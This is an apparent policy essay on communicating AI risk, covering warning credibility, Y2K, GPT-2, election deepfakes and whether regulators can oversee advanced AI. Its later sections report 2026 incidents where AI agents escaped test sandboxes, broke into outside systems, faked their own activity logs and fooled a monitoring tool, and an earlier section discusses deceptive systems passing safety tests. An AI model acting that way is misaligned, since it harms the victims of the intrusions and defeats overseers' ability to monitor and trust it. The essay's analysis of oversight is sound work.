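Belief in the warning started at 50%, and three years without an attack have barely changed it. If the warning had been of a 50% annual risk, the chance of three years without an attack would have been only 12.5%, and belief in the warning would have fallen to about 11%.

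| Annual risk in the warning | Belief at the start | After 3 quiet years | After 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 47% | 39% |
| 20% | 50% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 0.1% |

In each row, the alternative is a risk of 0.5%. Belief in the 5% risk would fall to 11% after about 45 years without the predicted harm.

If precautions cut both the 50% risk and the 0.5% risk by nine tenths, three years without harm would lower belief in the more alarming warning only to about 46%. But an advocate can claim after any such period that precautions worked, so the claim needs evidence beyond the absence of harm.

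Near-certain warnings lose credibility fastest, and people may also hear them most. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) studied forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), 48 of 79 forecasts made since 1970 had passed their dates by the end of 2020 without the predicted disaster, and about 43% of the 79 had expressed no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts and other people in less than half of theirs, so the public heard most from non-scientists, who had the weakest grounds for confidence.

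Rode points out that people can only observe a forecast of human extinction failing, because nobody would be left to record that it had come true. An unbroken run of failures is therefore weaker evidence against such forecasts than it seems. This reasoning doesn't apply to forecasts that ecosystems would collapse by a certain year, because many people would have survived to see the collapse.

### Y2K and the difficulty of proving prevention

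Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and could treat 2000 as 1900. The economist Ed Yardeni told a Senate committee in 1997 to expect severe economic damage, and a few writers predicted the end of modern society. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called the problem a "worldwide collective crisis" in early 1999. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

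Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to stay away, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Quiggin, an economist who had doubted the danger beforehand, thinks there were signs by the middle of 1999 that it was overstated. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed in 1999, so the same ratio implied that none would fail in 2000. He would have repaired in advance only the few systems that could never be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest when they broke.

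Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who ran Y2K consulting for Deloitte, makes the case for prevention in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) by listing faults that people found in time. When a Swedish nuclear plant tested its computers by setting the clocks forward, they shut the reactor down. Other faults were not found in time. Software in nine British hospitals miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. Thomas also weakens the Italian example. By one estimate, Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, about half as much per telephone line as the United States. Countries that started late could also use software that suppliers had already corrected, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies.

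Neither man is neutral, since Thomas sold the repairs and Quiggin had argued in print against them. But much of their evidence is compatible. Date errors in accounts and medical records were real, and programmers fixed thousands of them. The idea that chips embedded in lifts and factories would fail all at once was mostly wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defends the spending but records that experts had expected 2–3% of these chips to fail and that tests in late 1999 suggested 0.001%. Officials therefore had evidence against the most frightening predictions before the new year.

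Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the Y2K threat, partly to win attention, which he considers a necessary step. He also complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change, but the exaggeration probably helped cause that distrust.

Quiggin noticed that managers had little reason to be sceptical about Y2K. Anyone who advised waiting would be blamed if systems failed, while anyone who overspent could say the repairs had prevented failures. He found no serious evaluation afterwards. AI regulators will face the same incentives, and they could make later disputes easier to settle by recording the faults they find and the dangerous requests that companies block.

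### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. It released those in stages and published the full model in November, when its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that someone could train the model to write propaganda for white supremacists or jihadists, but OpenAI knew of nobody who had used it that way.

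The harms predicted for GPT-2 probably failed to arrive because the model wrote too unreliably to be worth misusing, not because OpenAI held it back. According to Georgetown University's CSET, several outside researchers replicated OpenAI's work in whole or in part during 2019, and one announced that he would release his version in defiance of the company. A determined propagandist could likely have done the same. OpenAI was too worried about GPT-2, but it was broadly right in warning that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable and coherent. By 2026, criminals were using far better models for fraud and hacking.

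GPT-2 is also an early example of using a concrete risk to prepare for AGI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field trying to build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Practicing in public on a mild risk is reasonable, but some people will remember only that the predicted harm didn't happen.

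The fear that AI would flood politics with lies returned before the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database of AI use in that year's elections. Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. According to a separate count, crude fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated ones in the American election.

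VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during European elections in 2024, and almost no evidence that they affected results. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the robocall in Joe Biden's voice took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Deepfakes did seem to make partisans angrier at the other side, a milder harm than the warnings had suggested.

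Kapoor and Narayanan think the theory behind the warnings was wrong. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but it doesn't make people more willing to believe it or help it reach them. If they are right, the danger won't grow much as the fakes improve. But databases can miss cases, and the prediction may have failed partly because it was early. In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* described a very different campaign season, with deepfakes in wide use. That still doesn't show that deepfakes change votes, which was the original fear.

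An unfulfilled warning can itself do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cautions that alarm about AI in elections could lead to poor policy and reduce the trust in democracy that the people raising the alarm hoped to protect.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Meteorologists have studied the "cry wolf" effect for decades, with mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 74% of American tornado warnings over one five-year period were false alarms. Most survey respondents badly underestimated this, with nearly 65% rating the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a scale from one to ten. Even so, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or other precautions. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such relationship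 in the southeastern United States and concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

The clearest sign that false alarms make people less likely to follow advice comes from a University of Washington experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. Those whose adviser was wrong in 68% of its recommendations to salt followed the advice less often than those whose adviser was wrong in 64%. The effect was moderate, and warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

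People also seem to care whether a mistaken warning was reasonable. Most of Trainor's respondents who understood the term "false alarm" volunteered a view on whether the warning had been justified. An overview from Victoria University of Wellington, *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), says that false alarms generally don't weaken people's response if they understand the basis for the warning. Trust can collapse when they don't. After repeated false sirens in the American town of Carnation, one resident quoted in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* said she would wait to find out whether the next one was real.

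These findings may not transfer well to AI. Someone who hears a tornado siren can usually see the storm and will hear many more sirens, but few people will ever see how close an AI system came to causing a catastrophe. An advocate who wants to keep the public's trust therefore has to explain more than a weather forecaster does, both when predicting a harm and after it fails to occur.

### The charge that bioterrorism claims outran the evidence

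*Propaganda or Science*, an essay that appeared before the first controlled uplift studies, made the most damaging criticism of this kind. It checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source language models. The best evidence was statements from Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see. The rest relied on a single experiment in which participants used a model to look for dangerous information, with no control group to show how much they could have found with an ordinary search engine. The essay called this "an illusion of evidence", because a long list of citations made the case look far better supported than it was.

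The experimenters accepted that their paper did not show that existing open models raised the risk, but they stood by their warning about future models. Another reader agreed that the research was weak but thought the essay exaggerated in places and understated the case for concern.

The critic was right about the evidence at the time. Models have since beaten experts on many written tests, so the warning about future systems now looks more accurate than the claim about existing ones. But novices in the largest laboratory trial gained much less from AI than forecasters had expected. Supporters of bioweapons rules can reasonably say that the danger has not arrived yet, but they can't claim that the evidence was always strong.

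GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues in a better way, by converting capability test results into low, middle and high estimates of annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar middle figures, though all were very uncertain. Critics can dispute each step of such an estimate, and if a few years pass without such an epidemic, it can be revised without discrediting the people who made it.

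### When a danger looks solved

A successful policy can also mislead people. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky fears that people who know only the simple dangers will stop worrying about AI once those look solved. He compares judging an AI system's safety to testing the cyclist Lance Armstrong for doping, which Armstrong hid so well that he seemed unusually clean for years. An AI system that has only learned to appear well-behaved may pass the same tests as one that behaves well.

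If a safe system would pass a test 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95% of the time, a pass lowers a 50% probability of deception only to 49%. Officials could watch a model pass such tests for years and learn very little, while the public took each pass as good news.

This is a particular problem for advocates who use bioweapons as a stand-in for loss of control. Suppose DNA screening and better safeguards made AI-assisted biological attacks very unlikely. A legislator who had voted for an AI testing office only to prevent such attacks could sensibly vote to close it. Advocates would have to explain that they had been worried about something else. California's law is less exposed to this problem than many speeches were, because it names loss of control and deception as well as weapons.

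### Warnings about AGI have dates too

People who argue from AGI's stakes also risk losing credibility when predictions fail, because they often say when they expect AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* even has a year in its title.

A forecast with a specific date lets people test the forecaster quickly. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, another gives 20%, and an official trusts them equally. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the official's belief that the first person is the better forecaster should fall from 50% to 20%. In the earlier example, it would take about 30 years without the predicted harm for belief in a 5% annual risk to fall that far.

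If AGI did not arrive by a predicted date, that would be evidence against the forecast's timing, but it would reveal little about whether people could control a superhuman system, because none would exist yet. The public may not make that distinction. If AGI took until the late 2030s, politicians who had acted on the warnings of 2023 might look foolish just as the danger was becoming serious, and they would be hard to persuade again.

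One reply is that AI will have changed the world so much by then that nobody will think the concern was unfounded. Events in 2026 support this. Models learned to break into much harder test networks within months, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was a mild example of loss of control. But people who use AI every day without harm may still conclude that the concern was unfounded, and some will take the Hugging Face attack as proof that such incidents are manageable, since it caused no known deaths.

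Tone also affects credibility. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, warns that a speaker who sounds 99% sure of doom gives busy listeners an easy reason to dismiss the whole argument, even if the figure follows from assumptions the speaker is willing to explain. Rode and Fischbeck advise climate scientists to establish a record with smaller, shorter-term predictions first. AGI forecasters are well placed to do this because they can predict which tests models will pass next year and how long a task those models will be able to finish. An official could check those predictions long before deciding whether to believe a forecast about superintelligence.

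## Whether advocates should say what worries them most

Advocates can lose an official's trust if the official decides they are hiding their real reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this happens to people who fear superintelligence but talk about bioterrorism or deepfakes. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares gives the pair's four objections to substituting a lesser worry: it is dishonest, and people notice; it is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to a frank conversation about superintelligence; it leads governments to the wrong remedies; and there may be too little time to introduce the subject gradually.

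Soares grants that job loss and bioterrorism are real problems, and that advocates can build support by showing how different issues overlap. He objects only to advocates using these issues as stand-ins for what worries them most.

### Choosing an argument without deceiving anyone

People often choose arguments to suit their listeners, and this is the best reply to the charge of dishonesty. A mother who wants a pedestrian crossing because she worries about her own son may show the council accident figures. She deceives nobody if the figures are right, she thinks they justify the crossing, and she would mention her son if asked. An advocate can likewise tell a senator that a testing rule would make AI-assisted bioterrorism less likely. But he would be lying if he called bioterrorism the greatest danger from AI while believing that loss of control is a greater one.

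An advocate can more easily defend leaving out his greatest worry when he is arguing for one bill than when he is advising someone who relies on his judgement. Suppose the senator asks what she should worry about most, and he mentions only bioweapons and hacking. Both dangers may be real, but she will reasonably take his answer as an honest ranking and spend her limited time accordingly.

Soares thinks people notice because an advocate's reasons for considering an issue secondary also make their arguments about it sound slightly off. Listeners, he says, then conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. A little evidence suggests that opponents, at least, see past the framing, such as the source who dismissed Trump's cybersecurity order as something "doomers" wanted. But that source could have learned who feared extinction from advocates' public statements, and those who signed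 the 2023 extinction statement have little left to conceal.

### What policy groups leave out

In 2026, the French think tank head whose meetings after Mythos got no further than cyber risk also described how advocates soften their message. He said that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely with him are vague about it in public. His own organisation removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation. They hoped this would gain them access, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore the rest. His organisation hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks.

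The joint submission went well beyond concrete-risk framing, since an official who read it would not have learned even about hackers.

His team also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. Fewer than 1% explicitly discussed extinction or something comparable, though about 7% raised some form of loss of control. He takes these figures as a sign of self-censorship, but many of the organisations may have cared more about other issues.

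He counts 40 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and he thinks only about three of them have gone much further. He says the count has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023, when it was "a handful". That rate doesn't fit the counts well. If a handful means five, a rise to 40 over about 40 months is three doublings, or one every 13 months.

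He admits that he wants more funding for such work and tells readers to discount his views accordingly. Outsiders also can't check what other groups' staff told him in private. He accepts that an advocate may sensibly leave out their main concern in a first meeting if the recommendation doesn't depend on understanding catastrophic risk. But he worries that officials who adopt a rule without knowing the reason for it can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

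### How people respond to frank warnings

Soares's evidence that officials will listen comes mainly from his own meetings. At one dinner, guests concerned about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorists. An elected official replied that he was much more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, which he thought someone could build within three years. The story is a good reason not to underestimate politicians. But officials who accept such invitations are probably more interested in the subject than most, and the head of the French think tank says that many people who organise summits or work at the UN have never discussed it.

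*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how opinions changed at a Harvard talk by Soares that drew about 180 people. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a physicist, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from broad answer bands, so the median could only move in large steps. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

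This audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already very worried. For comparison, the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered a similar question with 5%. No comparison group heard a talk about hacking instead, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience survey also had no questions about particular policies. It shows that a frank talk can shift the views of receptive newcomers, but Soares needs to show much more than that about Congress.

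National polls suggest that voters aren't put off by the subject. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 84% agreed that Congress should make sure the country addresses the risk of losing control of AI. 82% said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. The institute is an advocacy group, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them. Still, national-security testing, a more conventional idea, drew only 59%, the lowest support among eight descriptions of federal oversight.

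Frank warnings also sound less eccentric than they used to. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 leading AI researchers publicly backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of possible extinction. One of them, Paul Christiano, said that "most people could die".

But voters can believe a warning without making it a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% thought it likely and named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise,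 but expecting extinction seems to have made surprisingly little difference to whether voters named AI as a top issue.

### Remedies and deadlines

Soares's point about remedies is most persuasive if only a halt would be adequate. A government that fears bioterrorists can screen DNA orders and require safeguards on chatbots, and a company could comply with both rules while building superintelligence. Soares says he and Yudkowsky have watched friends in policy promote the bioterrorism problem for years without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence.

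People who think gradually stronger rules might be enough have less reason to accept this. California's SB 53 already covers some losses of control, and a later amendment could lower the threshold that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported. Voters seem to prefer this approach. The AI Policy Institute's respondents favoured mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The description of those standards mentioned both bioweapons and AI that evades human control, so it combined the two framings. But when the only alternative was no regulation, respondents favoured a temporary ban by 63% to 17%.

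Both sides can argue from the shortage of time. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, advocates can't spend a decade moving officials from concerns about chatbots to concerns about extinction. For the same reason, a modest measure that can pass this year may be worth more than a better one that requires persuading hundreds of people. Frank persuasion is slow too. The head of the French think tank cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. He concludes that one meeting with a busy official does almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same concern repeatedly from independent people.

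An advocate can ask for a modest bill and explain the larger fear in the same meeting. This could encourage some officials to race toward AGI, but the advocate won't have to reveal the real reason later.

### People for whom concrete risks are the subject

The argument for candour doesn't apply to people who already say what worries them most. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. The group takes long-term risks seriously but thinks AGI is a poor basis for policy.

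One of their complaints is that talk of AGI makes building it seem inevitable when it is a choice. If everyone assumes that AGI is coming, governments ask how to align it with human values and stop asking which systems people want, who should build them and under what constraints. This is a fair criticism of company leaders who present AGI as inevitable. It applies much less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

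Müller and Spielkamp also object to false precision. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe come from asking experts for their opinions about something unprecedented, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin flip by repeated trials. Some philosophers then multiply even a 1% chance by an enormous number of future people, so that it outweighs any present concern. But the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on counting future people. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today already means 80 million expected deaths, though the 1% itself is still open to doubt because of where it comes from.

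Müller and Spielkamp's last complaint is that extinction looks like a neutral topic because everybody opposes it, and so it displaces real political disputes about power and rights. AlgorithmWatch would rather develop ways to assess AI's effects on fundamental rights, and investigate algorithmic discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. Müller and Spielkamp are therefore unlikely to see bills about bioweapons and cyberattacks as a victory for focusing on concrete risks.

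Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the AGI framing, but they are more interested in catastrophes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's defences whatever AI turns out to do. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Institute, explains that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint. A hospital that has fixed its software, by contrast, is still protected once criminals can download a model that is good at hacking. They concede that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it is easier to justify interventions aimed at AI companies than at society as a whole.

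Their argument leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes, as a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, points out. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the argument's factual claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. Even so, Kapoor (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with contributors to *AI 2027*. They all think AI will mostly behave like an ordinary tool until strong AGI appears, if it does, and their near-term policy priorities overlap substantially. People can therefore support the same rules while being open about their opposite expectations.

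### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Many people who work on present harms think that talk of extinction is itself harmful. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a takeover is very unlikely because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres. People would have many chances to intervene before AI could do without them, because they would first have to automate everything from mining to shipping. They also argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers.

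*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of this argument with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered those ratings.

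In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Overall, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

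These experiments measured what ordinary people thought just after reading headlines. Richards and colleagues are at least as concerned that extinction warnings divert legislators' time and funders' money, but there is less evidence about that. One researcher who looked for signs of distraction in late 2023 found that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as extreme risks. That August, the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, more than twice its previous largest grant to the group. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI summit that November were on subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows what the White House, the foundation or the summit's organisers would have done without the extinction warnings.

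Some of the public think extinction risk from AI competes with other problems for attention. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 26% of Americans disagreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, 36%, or about 9% of the population, mentioned that other priorities, often climate change, mattered more.

### Worrying more and wanting rules

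*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* tested the common assumption among advocates that frightening people about AI will make them support regulation. Johanna Roniger gave 1,200 Americans a frightening article about existential risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, and the differences between them could easily have been due to chance. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, and 9% of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Roniger, who ran the study for a master's degree, cautions that she tested too many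 things without firm hypotheses.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was most likely to make them act and which was least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. This ranking is good evidence of which subjects people prefer, but it doesn't measure whether the messages change minds. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, also found in focus groups that people who worried about their jobs rarely saw jobs as a reason for political action.

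Concrete messages can be misleading too. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a poll by Blue Rose Research (2026) that tested an advert claiming AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF, which is wary of AI regulation, says no credible research supports that figure. It also complains that the pollster led with the 69% who thought superintelligence would be mostly harmful, and buried a finding that 44% were optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic. Both results can be right, since many people may like their chatbot but not want superintelligence.

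Advocates can make loss of control concrete. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked almost 6,200 Americans when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. About 70% supported them if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant.

A real incident may help even more. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants reacted to a speech about AI. In July, participants supported six policies, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The speech cited warnings from company heads, which conservatives found unconvincing. For the August groups, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face,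 and participants no longer dismissed future catastrophes as scaremongering. Engagious recommends starting with present harms, then describing the attack, then raising larger dangers and specific rules. This is promising for advocates who want to be open, but Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the speech, so the attack story may not fully explain the different reactions.

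A message that changes opinions may not lead anyone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people. The models changed attitudes and got people to sign real petitions, but the researchers found no evidence that the two effects were correlated. This matters for groups such as ControlAI, which now warn the public directly, after a decade in which donors mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The number of those viewers who later contacted a legislator would be a better measure of success than how worried they felt.

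## Whether offices built for concrete harms can oversee superhuman systems

Anyone who supports rules on hacking or bioweapons partly to prepare for superintelligence is betting that the offices those rules create will still be useful when it arrives. Such offices inspect companies, test models, receive incident reports, investigate failures and occasionally order a company to stop an activity. The powers to demand documents and question people carry over best to superhuman systems. Testing and incident reporting would need large changes, and almost no office can order a company to stop developing a system.

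Nobody can try these functions on a superhuman system yet. But a mild version of the same problem occurred in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered real outside systems without permission, several of them during tests.

### Who noticed the 2026 break-ins

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were apparently looking for the answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

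OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which took a day to find that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

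| What happened in 2026 | Who found out |
|---|---|
| January: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | Anthropic, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR |
| From April: three Claude models break into three organisations | Anthropic, on 24 July, by searching its records |
| May and August: an Anthropic test model submits 20 visa applications to the State Department | Anthropic, in late September |
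| July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face at the time, and OpenAI days later |
| Reported in August: Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online during a British government test | AISI, which was running the test |

No regulator was the first to find out about any of the companies' own tests, and it is unclear whether the companies had to tell one. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face or the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models.

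The state's conclusion about OpenAI is debatable. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like the kind of deception of a developer that SB 53 covers. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and KQED reads that as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this test was designed to measure hacking. The state could still argue that the faked logs did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

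European law is not much clearer. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but doesn't make clear how serious they have to be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later discovery known as the RubyGems incident. It did file one on another occasion, though Hennis (2026) doubts that the law required it, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

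The White House announced its own disclosure requirement in October. The day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force declared that immediate disclosure was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders did not say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose.

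### Why incident reports may come too late

A reporting requirement can't give officials information that the company doesn't have. California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident. If the law had covered the Claude break-ins, Anthropic's report would have been due on 8 August, more than three months after the earliest break-in. To be useful against a system that hides what it does, the rule would also have to require companies to keep full records and search them.

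After its first review missed the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer inspection and had Claude read those. No office could read that many by hand, and automated monitoring can fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning convinced the tool that the surroundings were simulated. A superhuman system's reasoning would presumably be even more convincing to such a tool.

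Officials could also receive more reports than they could use. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed guardrails, tried to evade monitors or done something similar. Most were not known to have hurt anyone, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Spending an hour on each of 20,000 reports would occupy about eleven officials for a year.

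Still, minor incidents are the ones worth hearing about. Safety reporting works in aviation because investigators learn from one crash or near miss and prevent the next. This approach fails if people can't recover from the first serious accident. Hugging Face could shut its attackers out, but a superhuman system that had copied itself to thousands of computers might leave nobody able to act on the report.

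OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and its agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A rule that covered escapes from a test environment, even harmless ones, might have alerted officials in time. The Super Intelligence Force plans a similar reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

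### What the FTC can reach

The Federal Trade Commission was not created to deal with AI, but it used its powers to question chatbot companies about children. By the autumn of 2026, it was using the same powers to investigate break-ins by unreleased models.

News of the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) investigation of AI labs broke one day after AI companies signed the White House's self-regulatory accord, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). On 14 October the commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant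 costs and change how it designs its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

Such powers matter because voluntary access has limits. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the two groups produced a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined them to an 18-day period beginning on 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. The FTC can ask about the safeguards, the response and events outside the 18-day period.

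Anthropic gave METR wider access, including permission for employees to share confidential information. Anthropic did this voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could withhold such access.

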